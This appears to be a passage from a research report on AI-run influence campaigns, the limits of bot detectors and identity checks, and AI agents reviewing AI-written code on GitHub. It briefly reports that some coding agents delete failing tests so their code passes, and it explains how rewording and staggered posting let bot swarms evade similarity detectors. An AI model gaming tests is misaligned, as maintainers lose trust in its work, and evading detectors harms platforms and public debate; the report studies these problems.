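A few studies are independent of what AI companies choose to publish. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, runs a yearly test in which it creates inauthentic posts, buys fake engagement for them from commercial sellers and checks how much of it the platforms remove. Because the researchers paid for the engagement, they know the total, a figure missing from takedown reports. In the sixth round, X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, a notable improvement for the platform. The posts weren't political and the test doesn't measure persuasion, but it shows that takedowns can miss a lot of fake activity even when it is cheap and mass-produced.

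Other researchers start from public posts. *Digital yard signs*, a report from Clemson University, documented at least 686 AI-run accounts that tried to influence the 2024 American election. They had written more than 130,000 posts, or about 190 each. In *Manufactured debate*, Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments posted in the year to March 2026 on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of European public broadcasters. They found political campaigns, commercial spam and hate speech spread by bots. These comments were more likely to be read than most of those in Sneer Review, because they appeared under the posts of major news organisations. Some of the accounts behind them may not have used a language model.

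These studies make it likely that the takedown reports cover only a fraction of the fake accounts in use, but they don't show that the undetected accounts change anyone's mind.

Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and it could help here. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ operations, and m of them appear on both lists, the total is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m.

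If an outside group found 20 operations and 6 of them were among OpenAI's 30, the estimated total would be 30 × 20 / 6 = 100. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but the companies pass each other tips. Anthropic, for example, found the Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI. Such tips increase the overlap between the lists, which would make the estimate too low.

### Bots against bots

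The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no confirmed case of rival operators' fake accounts arguing with each other, although there are so many fake accounts that some should. The reports do describe single operators taking both sides of an argument. The Sneer Review team, for example, posted comments for and against closing USAID. Anthropic also banned an account, apparently connected to the commercial intelligence company S2T, that was generating posts for both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. It had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts, but Anthropic caught the operation early and doesn't think anyone had used them.

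Online discussion of Iran is probably the best place to look for opposing influence operations replying to each other. Anthropic's 2026 report describes operations by Iranian state propaganda bodies and another by people linked to the exiled opposition group MEK, with both sides active on X, Instagram and Telegram. Wackenreuther and colleagues found more coordinated fake activity about Iran than about any other topic. Accounts from opposing operations may well have met under the same post, but recognising such an encounter would take evidence about both operations. An AI company sees only its own customers' prompts, and the other operator's bot would look like any other angry user to the model writing the replies.

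## Finding bots when most accounts may be bots

An AI company can recognise a bot operation from its customers' prompts, but everyone else has to rely on what accounts do in public. In 2023, some Twitter bots exposed themselves by tweeting ChatGPT's refusals to write what they had requested. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

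In a sample of 100 of these accounts, about three-quarters seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT rather than to bots. But the researchers noticed that some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites. They found 1,140 accounts that did so and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. It mainly promoted cryptocurrency, often using stolen selfies.

The bots followed, retweeted and replied to one another. On average, each bot followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas follower counts among real accounts vary enormously. About 0.2% of pairs of bots had exchanged a reply, compared with 0.016% of pairs among the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

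Botometer, a tool that weighs more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account, recognised almost none of the bots. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's text classifier looked better, as its average score over an account's tweets separated the bots from 1,140 human accounts with an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of bots found with the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

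Yang and Menczer then tried the same method on 1,986 random accounts, and it labelled 815 as bots. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors, since even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off.

Searching posts for AI refusal messages caught only careless operators, because others can block these messages with a simple keyword filter or use models that rarely refuse anything. Detectors now have to rely on the text of posts, the behaviour of each account, links among accounts, or proof of identity.

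### The text of a post

Text detectors rely on people and language models choosing words differently enough to show in a single post. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested this with 505,159 AI-written posts on 11 controversial topics, such as abortion and Brexit. The posts came from four OpenAI and Meta models, in their ordinary versions and after further training on real tweets. The table shows how often three kinds of judge were right about GPT-4o.

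| Author of the AI posts | Classifier trained on that model's posts | GPTZero | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 99.9% | 94.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o trained further on 2,000 tweets | 71.6% | 49.4% | 53.9% |

Humans wrote half the posts in the classifier tests, so guessing would score 50%. Even the 71.6% score is optimistic, because reaching it requires a large sample of posts that the defender already knows came from that particular model.

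Detectors worked on some models they hadn't been trained on, but not others. A classifier trained on posts by an ordinary Llama model was right about ordinary GPT-4o posts 97.8% of the time. But one trained on ordinary GPT-4o posts scored only 50.5% on posts by a version of GPT-4o with further training. All the models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

Even a perfect text detector would be of little use on a forum of agents such as Moltbook. It would label nearly everything there as model-written, without showing which accounts were honest or who had told them what to write. On ordinary platforms, many people now use a model to polish or translate their posts. Dawkins and colleagues point out that this can help people writing in a second language, and that text detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often than others.

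### The behaviour of an account

Other detectors use an account's profile, followers, posting times and mix of activities. They rely on people having recognisable habits and limits, such as sleeping and typing slowly. Most learn to tell humans from bots using accounts that someone has already labelled.

Reliably labelled bot data are scarce. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) used tweets from 2017 and 2018, and noted that no public dataset of confirmed, manually labelled bots driven by language models existed. The fox8 data come close, but Yang and Menczer couldn't guarantee that ChatGPT had written all the bots' posts. They also took their human accounts from older collections, with tweets written years before ChatGPT. A detector could therefore score well on these data by learning to tell old tweets from new ones.

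A detector that does well on one dataset may do poorly on another. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) compares detectors and reports that one of them, LMBot, was 89.7% accurate on the fox8 data but 48.5% accurate on BotSim-24, a set of simulated bots driven by a language model. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on older Twitter data and tested them on three simulated bot networks. Accuracy was 67% to 78% for detectors using account data, 51% to 68% for one using text, and 71% to 90% for those using connections between accounts.

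Accuracy can also hide poor performance. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) used a language model to detect bots in Cresci-2017, an older Twitter dataset. The model was 80.7% accurate, but it found only 46.4% of the bots, and only 58.2% of the accounts it flagged were bots. These figures imply that about 22% of the accounts were bots, so labeling every account human would have been about 78% accurate.

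In a population of agents, there is no human baseline to compare accounts against. On Moltbook, it was hard to tell from an account's posting rhythm whether a person was in control. If a person lets an agent use their account for part of the day, the account will show both human and automated habits.

### Links among accounts

A third approach is to look for accounts that act too much alike, rather than judge whether any single account looks human. The analyst lists what each account did, such as the links it shared and the minutes in which it posted, then connects any two accounts with enough in common and treats tight clusters as suspect. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this method assumes legitimate users show some individuality in what they do online.

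Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested five such signals on campaigns they had created, so they knew which accounts belonged to the campaigns. They started with real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in mid-2025, then added 5 to 20 channels written by a language model. Each added channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with posts promoting a fictional claim.

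Each score in the table is the chance that a campaign channel ranks as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Where it worked | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (perfect) | Reworded posts (0.36–0.53) |
| Same web link | Posts with a shared link (perfect) | Posts without one (no use) |
| Same posting time | Posts within five minutes (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
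| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names (0.86–0.93) | Campaigns of only five channels (0.63) |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day (1.00) | One vague campaign post a day (0.87–0.94) |

Similarity in meaning was clearly the best signal, and it worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. For quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, even though the scores of 0.87 to 0.94 look respectable. This is because ordinary channels that relay the same news agencies looked more alike than the campaign channels did.

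Catching 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect meant also flagging 16.6% of ordinary channels. With ten campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, that is 8 correct flags and about 32 false ones. The false flags were also uneven, affecting 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but a platform that acted on such flags would treat some political communities worse than others.

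In a second test, a language model also wrote the posts of 120 ordinary channels, and every signal failed. The similar-meaning signal scored only 0.57 to 0.61, and catching 80% of the campaign meant flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary channels. This was partly because the campaign channels published more cover posts this time, but the larger cause was that the typical ordinary channel had a similarity score of 6.1, compared with 0.14 for real channels.

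The simulated channels also picked up the campaign's claims. In each of two runs where some of them followed campaign channels that posted reworded claims, 15 ordinary channels repeated the claims in their own words. None did so when no ordinary channels followed the campaign. In each run, the detector flagged 11 of these 15 channels, but only about half of the other ordinary channels. An agent that repeats a campaign's claims without being part of it is therefore more likely than other ordinary agents to be mistaken for a member.

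### Honest agents that look coordinated

This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 accounts each comment on one of that day's 50 news stories, every day. A detector flags any two accounts that choose the same story on at least 5 days out of 30.

If the accounts belong to people who choose at random, two of them match on a given day with probability 1/50, so they match on 0.6 days a month on average. The chance of 5 or more matches in a month is about 0.03%. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the detector would flag one or two of them by chance.

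Now suppose the accounts are agents with different owners but the same model. None has any contact with the others. Each has a 60% chance of choosing the story that the model finds most striking, and otherwise picks at random from the other 49. The chance that two agents match on a given day is

0.6² + 0.4² / 49 ≈ 0.363,

which comes to about 11 days a month. The chance of at least 5 matches is 99.5%, so the detector would flag about 4,925 of the 4,950 pairs.

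Raising the threshold to 22 days would clear nearly all honest pairs. But it would also miss a real campaign whose accounts choose the same story on ten days a month, even though that much overlap would be obvious among human accounts. A better method is to compare suspects with independent agents that have the same model and similar instructions, and look for more overlap than those agents show. Outsiders rarely know which model an account uses, so platforms are better placed to make this comparison if they require owners to declare the model.

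Real agents are less uniform than those in the example, but similar problems arise on Moltbook. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for coordinated "puppet" accounts among 174,458 agents. They flagged 66.1% on at least one of four signals, 37.0% on at least two, and only 32 accounts on three or more.

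| Signal | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|
| Three or more posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Near-duplicate posts | 80,960 |
| More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| More than ten accounts posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

Almost all the flags came from rapid posting and duplicate text. Rapid posting shows automation, which is normal on a forum for bots. Duplicate text can come from one agent repeating itself or from many unconnected owners using the same token-minting format. Only the last signal requires different accounts to act together, and it flagged 27.

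Lu and colleagues checked 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. They don't explain how they determined that accounts were under common control, which is seldom possible from posts alone. They call 66.1% a lower bound because their method misses reworded duplicates. It may be a lower bound for scripted posting, but it could easily be far too high as an estimate of secret coordination.

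Links between accounts can still expose a common operator when the pattern is specific enough. The four mass commenters that Li found on Moltbook repeatedly commented on the same posts 12 seconds apart, which a shared model can't explain.

### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that future campaigns will be much harder to pick out. *Science* published the article in January 2026. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that

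- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue shared goals while varying what they write,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can operate on several platforms.

In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst describe false consensus as the main danger. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm of bots can make an opinion look more widely held than it is. They compare a swarm to a social organism, in contrast to older botnets that worked like megaphones. Because its accounts would write differently and post at different times, a swarm could escape detectors that look for suspicious similarity.

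Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. They acknowledge that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. They argue that such campaigns were limited by the human labour they required, and that AI removes this limit. However, the recent takedown reports describe many operators who used AI and still found hardly any audience, so labour may not have been the main obstacle.

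Each case so far fits only part of the definition. The commercial network of 100 personas that Anthropic found had lasting identities and worked on two platforms, but there is no evidence that its accounts learned from one another's results. The agents on DseWiki did learn from one another and had no human organiser, but each lasted less than an hour and kept no memory of its own.

Later research has tested some of the argument. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found support for the claim that older detectors fail against varied, staggered posts, but also showed that comparing the meanings of posts can still catch a campaign that posts often. *IO Factory* (2026) measures a campaign's effect by running a simulated population with and without it and counting only the extra movement towards the campaign's goal. This is a better measure than views or likes, provided the simulated people respond as real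 ones would. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, have since extended the warning to Africa.

The *Science* article recommends continuous monitoring with public audits, optional labels on posts that probably come from a swarm, and an international network of researchers to share evidence. It also suggests testing detectors on simulated swarms, but *TeleTwin* reveals a problem with this. A detector meant for real users should not be tuned against a simulated background in which everyone sounds alike. Adding artificial campaigns to real posts works better, at least while people write most of those posts.

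### Digg's untrustworthy votes

Digg, a site launched in 2004 where users vote on links, experienced this problem. It returned under new ownership and opened to the public in January 2026. According to 9to5Mac, Digg planned to combine several signs of trustworthiness, and some communities might have asked members to prove they owned a product before posting about it.

Digg closed on 13 March. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next*, chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers had noticed within hours that Google still ranked links from Digg highly. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but still couldn't trust the votes, comments and engagement on the site.

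Votes are especially hard to check because they contain no text. A platform can only examine the account, its connections and its timing, and an account may have cast just a few votes. A new site also has few real votes to outweigh the false ones. If 50 bots each vote once for a post, they supply 71% of its votes when it has 20 real ones, but less than 5% when it has 1,000.

Digg also gave reasons other than bots. Daily Dot quotes the company as saying it hadn't found the right "product-market fit", and disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026) quotes its admission that it had underestimated people's loyalty to existing platforms. These problems probably made each other worse, since fake votes have more influence when there are few real users and also give those users a reason to leave.

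Digg's account is plausible but hard to verify. The number of banned accounts means little without the total, and the company didn't say how many votes were fake or how many of the bots used language models. Spammers seeking higher Google rankings could do much of this with simple scripts. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) reported that Digg would rebuild with a smaller team and its founder Kevin Rose would return full-time in April.

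### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit, Digg's much larger rival, chose to label some bots and ask suspicious accounts for proof that a person was present. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced plans for labels in February, according to Business Today's *Reddit to roll out bot labels* (2026). He gave the details on 25 March in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)".

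Reddit gives an "[App]" label to accounts that use automation in permitted ways. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), developers can register their bots to receive the label, which was due to appear on profiles from 31 March. Reddit also promised better tools for reporting suspected bots and said it would keep removing spam accounts. MediaPost puts these removals at about 100,000 a day. That figure doesn't measure how many spam accounts Reddit misses or how many of the removed accounts came from the same few operators.

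The human checks apply only in what Huffman called "rare" cases. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that signs of automated posting can trigger a check and Reddit may restrict an account that fails. Users can respond with a passkey, a login credential stored on a device and unlocked with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Engadget describes only on-device checks like this, but Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) also lists World ID, a service co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's irises to give each person a single credential.

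These methods prove different things. A passkey shows that someone could unlock a device, but one person can hold passkeys for many accounts. World ID is meant to show that the holder is a distinct person. Neither shows who writes the posts. Reddit's approach doesn't check most users or ask for their real names, but it relies on the behavioural detectors to decide whom to check, so a bot that never looks suspicious is never checked.

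Labels help in a more limited way, by letting readers discount registered bots and letting Reddit treat undisclosed automation as a breach of its rules. But operators who want their bots to look like many different people won't register them.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is evidence that a real and distinct person is behind an account, without necessarily revealing who they are. It relies on people being harder to copy than accounts. If each person could have only one account, the operator of the fox8 network would have needed the credentials of 1,140 people. That would have made the network much more expensive, though not impossible.

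Identity checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously. Cryptography can make this possible. For example, a credential could produce a different fixed pseudonym for each site, so a site could refuse a second account from the same person without learning their name or tracking them elsewhere.

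Such a system still assumes that the person who passed the check controls what the account does. That assumption fails when someone steals the account, or when its owner rents it out or hands it to an agent. Schroeder and colleagues recommend repeating the checks to catch hijackers. This would work against a thief who can't produce the owner's face or device, but not when the owner is paid to lend the account and can pass the check whenever the site asks. *IO Factory* mentions a related practice, "cyborg propaganda", in which real people's accounts spread AI-written content that follows a central plan.

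Repeated checks would at least make rented accounts more expensive to use. If each account were checked monthly, an operator renting 1,000 accounts would need the owners' help to pass 12,000 checks a year. That may cost more than a small site or a spammer's target is worth, though a government could probably afford it. More frequent checks would raise the cost further, but they would also burden honest users and give the platform more opportunities to collect sensitive data.

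A platform shouldn't demand strong proof that an account belongs to a distinct person for every action. It could let anyone read and comment under a pseudonym, and ask for that proof only where the number of people matters, such as in votes that decide what everyone sees. People could still rent accounts, but someone without identity documents could take part in the discussion.

Forums for agents could use the same idea, although nobody there needs to prove that they are human. If each agent had to be privately linked to its owner, the site could count one vote per owner instead of one per agent. Someone with 88 agents would have no more votes than someone with one. But votes from agents that use the same model still wouldn't be fully independent.

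## GitHub: AI agents reviewing code by AI agents

Reviewers on a software project are expected to read a change before it becomes part of a program that other people run, whereas an upvote on a forum may come from an account that checked nothing. On GitHub, agents now write many of these changes and review many of them. Researchers have begun to measure how often that happens and whether an AI review makes any difference.

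### From opening to merge

A project keeps its official code in a main branch. To propose a change, a contributor copies the code to a separate branch, edits it there and saves the edits as commits. The contributor then opens a pull request, which displays every added and deleted line alongside a description. Automated tests usually run straight away. Reviewers can comment on single lines or on the whole change, and submit each review as a comment, an approval or a request for changes. The contributor responds with new commits until a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, merges the change into the main branch or closes the pull request. Many projects block merging until a pull request has a set number of approvals.

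Products such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin write code and open pull requests on GitHub. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that some agents remove failing tests to get their code to pass. Several of these products also review code, as does CodeRabbit, which only reviews. By GitHub's count, Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and agents are involved in more than one in five reviews on the site. Both figures include reviews of code that people wrote.

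A developer can request a Copilot review from a menu, and it usually arrives in less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub. By default, the review is only a comment and doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires. Since 1 September 2026, projects have been able to turn on a setting that lets Copilot submit approvals that do count (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). New commits cancel Copilot's approval. A person who asks Copilot to write a pull request can't give the required approval themselves, so they need another reviewer to approve it.

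The studies below use data from April 2026 or earlier, when AI reviewers mostly commented, so they can't show what happens when Copilot's approval counts.

### Finding AI on both sides

GitHub has no field that records which AI product wrote a pull request. For *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) started with 4.56 million pull requests since January 2024 that agents might have written, and kept those with a product's signature. A signature could be text that the product adds automatically, such as the line in which Claude Code lists Claude as a co-author, or, for some products, an account that only the vendor controls. A branch name beginning with "codex/" didn't count, because anyone can type one. The signature requirement excluded 38% of the candidates, nearly all because the branch name was the only evidence.

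That left 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and in 45,269, a different product reviewed it. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. Same-product review grew from 40 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third, and cross-product review grew from 57 to 25,492.

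The counts are minimums because agents can work without leaving a signature. The 8.8% could be too high or too low. AI reviewers are easier to find than AI authors because they mostly post from their vendors' accounts. The method therefore probably misses more agent-written pull requests than AI reviews.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews, so humans may also have reviewed any of these pull requests.

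| Product that wrote the code | Pull requests with AI review | Share with same-product review |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 583 | 91.8% |
| Google Jules | 478 | 0% |
| Sweep AI | 200 | 50.0% |

Copilot reviewing Copilot makes up 80% of same-product review. The most common cross-product pairing is Copilot reviewing Codex, with 18,114 cases, followed by Google's Gemini Code Assist reviewing Codex (8,995) and CodeRabbit reviewing Codex (5,270). The differences in the table probably have more to do with how companies package their products than with any preference in the agents, since a company that sells a writing agent and a reviewer together will produce a lot of same-product review.

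Copilot's users can choose among several models, so when Copilot reviews code that Copilot wrote, the reviewing model may differ from the one that wrote the code. Products from different companies may also run on the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't see which model was used, so their figures can't show how independent the reviews were.

### What the reviewers write, and when

CodeRabbit labels most of its comments, so Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare what it wrote about different agents' code. A "potential issue" is a suspected bug, a "refactor" comment suggests a better structure for code that works, and a "nitpick" is a minor point of style.

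| Product that wrote the code | Potential issue | Refactor | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 49.0% | 10.5% | 12.9% |
| Devin | 43.9% | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.0% | 35.0% | 7.8% |
| Cursor | 34.9% | 33.5% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI Codex | 29.9% | 29.2% | 20.5% |

Nobody checked whether the suspected bugs were real, and people may give these products different kinds of work in different programming languages, so these results don't show which product writes better code. The overall association between author and type of comment was also weak.

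AI reviews arrive quickly. The median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when a different product reviewed the code and 4.7 minutes when a product reviewed its own. Copilot, with a median of 17.7 minutes, dominates the same-product group, while Gemini Code Assist, with a median of half a minute, appears only in the cross-product group, so the gap doesn't show that products review their own code more carefully. Usable times were available for 32% of same-product pairs, compared with 79% of cross-product pairs. Since a Copilot review takes seconds once requested, most of those 17.7 minutes probably passed before the request. Copilot's coding agent, for example, requests a review when it finishes a task.

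People take much longer to review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that pull requests by Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, the longest of five products. Any AI review is likely to have been posted by then. A trust cascade could begin if the person relies on the AI's comments instead of checking the change themselves.

### How often a person takes part

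*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) counted human reviews of AI agents' pull requests. It used AIDev, a dataset introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), and included only projects with at least 100 GitHub stars.

Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers, and 31% had both. A person therefore left a visible review on about 16% of all the pull requests. The true level of human checking is probably higher, because Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, and a maintainer can read and merge a change without writing anything.

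These numbers look alarming until one compares them with human-written pull requests in the same projects.

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Of those, AI reviewers only | 58% | 53% |
| Of those, human reviewers only | 8% | 25% |
| Of those, both | 34% | 22% |
| Share of all pull requests with a human review | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether an agent or a human had written the code, and AI-only review was nearly as common for human-written code as for agent-written code. The type of project seems to matter more. In the projects in this table, 29% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, compared with an implied 74% in all other projects.

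The larger difference was in what people wrote. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. A human comment on an agent's code is therefore weaker evidence that somebody judged the code than a comment on a person's code. Many of the remaining comments only express thanks or say that the change looks good.

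### Whether anyone uses the suggestions

AI reviewers often propose exact replacement code, so researchers can check whether a project adopted it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300 established projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of 25,673 suggestions from people.

That comes to about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. But developers also had to deal with about 73,000 suggestions from agents that they didn't use, compared with 11,000 from people.

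Among 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply, the suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in another 16.4%. But in 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment was still useful. Adoption rates therefore understate the value of AI review.

Adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. On average, an adopted AI suggestion added 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for a human one.

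Developers' replies show a similar pattern. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that a developer had answered. Developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and passed 7.3% on to colleagues for discussion. The most common reason for rejection, at 43.3%, was that the problem didn't exist. In 23.7% of rejections, the developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose, for instance because the code was a prototype. The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

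Those answered comments were 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit left in these projects. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, and those who find it worthless may ignore it, so the acceptance rate for all comments could be higher or lower.

Both studies mostly cover code from human accounts. In Zhong and colleagues' data, agents started 155,397 review conversations, only 928 of them about an agent's code. Some of the "human" code surely came from AI tools running under a person's account, but in established projects the typical AI reviewer still seems to comment mainly on people's work.

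### Merge rates by type of reviewer

If AI review improved code, one might expect more reviewed pull requests to be good enough to merge. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes for 2,456 pull requests from AIDev that received comments but no approval or request for changes.

| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging |
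|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% |
| More AI than human | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% |
| More human than AI | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% |
| Human only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% |

The 23-point gap in merge rates between AI-only and human-only review is large, but it is only a correlation. Maintainers may spend time on changes they already want and leave the others to the AI, in which case changes reviewed only by AI would be merged less often even if the reviews had no effect. The middle rows fit this explanation, since merge rates rise sharply once any person takes part but little after that.

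Differences among the agents that wrote the pull requests could also produce such a gap. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports merge rates of 82.6% for pull requests by Codex and 59.0% for those by Claude Code. If Claude Code had written every pull request in the AI-only group and Codex every one in the human-only group, those rates alone would produce a gap of about 24 points. The real mix can't have been that extreme, but a milder imbalance could still explain part of the difference.

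Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy feedback for AI-only pull requests being closed without merging. In 60% of the 98 such cases, they found that fewer than a third of the AI's comments concerned anything important. But they didn't check the comments on the 127 that were merged. If those were equally noisy, noise wouldn't explain why the others were closed. Security scanners had also reviewed many of the 98, and they report possible weaknesses rather than review code in general.

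### Faster, but not clearly better

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of speed and quality, covering 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divides each project's history into a period before AI review, one with simple language-model reviewers, and one that began when an AI agent first reviewed a pull request. Unlike the simple reviewers, agents can look up other files and run tools before commenting.

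The projects fell into three groups. Quality is measured by the share of pull requests with at least one of six "review smells", warning signs such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines.

| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | Days of review per 1,000 lines, before AI and with agents | Pull requests with a warning sign, before AI and with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
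| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 → 6.0 | 83.8% → 85.8% |
| Early and heavily | 22% | 5.4 → 5.3 | 83.6% → 88.0% |
| Little at first, then agents quickly | 32% | 10.4 → 5.9 | 81.0% → 83.5% |

Reviews became significantly faster in the first and third groups. Warning signs became significantly more common in the second group, and quality did not improve in any of the groups.

Both measures have problems. Dividing by the number of lines makes review look faster when changes get bigger. If review takes one day, a 100-line change scores ten days per 1,000 lines and a 200-line change scores five. In the two groups that became faster, agents tended to be involved in larger changes, so change size may explain some of the gain. But some of the gain is probably real, because fewer pull requests in those groups waited more than two days for a decision when an agent started the review or several agents took part.

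The quality measure mainly reflects one warning sign, "review buddies", which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It was present in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of reviews involving agents. A project that uses one AI tool to review everything will almost always trigger it, however good the reviews are. The warning is still reasonable, because a single reviewer will keep missing the same things, but it doesn't measure bugs in the code. The study therefore shows that AI review didn't make the process look healthier, but it doesn't show whether the code got better or worse.

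The speed may come from people doing less of the review. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the code and posted a summary, and then a person added one short comment. In one case a human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. This saves effort if the agent was right, but lets a mistake through if it wasn't.

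Agent-written pull requests also tend to merge faster than human-written ones, whoever reviews them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that their median time to merge was shorter in every month from about May 2025. This could be because agents get easier tasks, or because developers merge their own agent's work without much discussion.

What happens to code after merging would be a better test of quality. Kraishan found that projects later reverted 6.1% of the pull requests written by Codex, about half the rate for people. These figures compare authors, so revert rates for AI-reviewed and human-reviewed code would be more useful here.

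### More pull requests for maintainers

GitHub released a public preview of Copilot's reviewer on 26 February 2025, and maintainers began using it at different times. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) could therefore go beyond a simple correlation. It compares 689 maintainers who adopted the reviewer with 1,902 who didn't, using difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. For example, if adopters went from 10 pull requests a month to 13 while non-adopters went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be one extra pull request a month, because the other two would probably have come anyway.

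By this method, adopting the reviewer led to about 10% more pull requests per maintainer and 14% more review comments per pull request. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and then fell below the level among non-adopters, while those from bots kept rising. People's pull requests also had about 14% fewer added lines.

This is the best evidence on cause and effect in this area, but it assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without Copilot. Maintainers chose when to start using it, and if some did so because they expected a busy period, the method would wrongly count the extra work as an effect of Copilot. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure hours. A maintainer who reviews 10% more pull requests may be more productive as well as more burdened, if each one now takes less effort.

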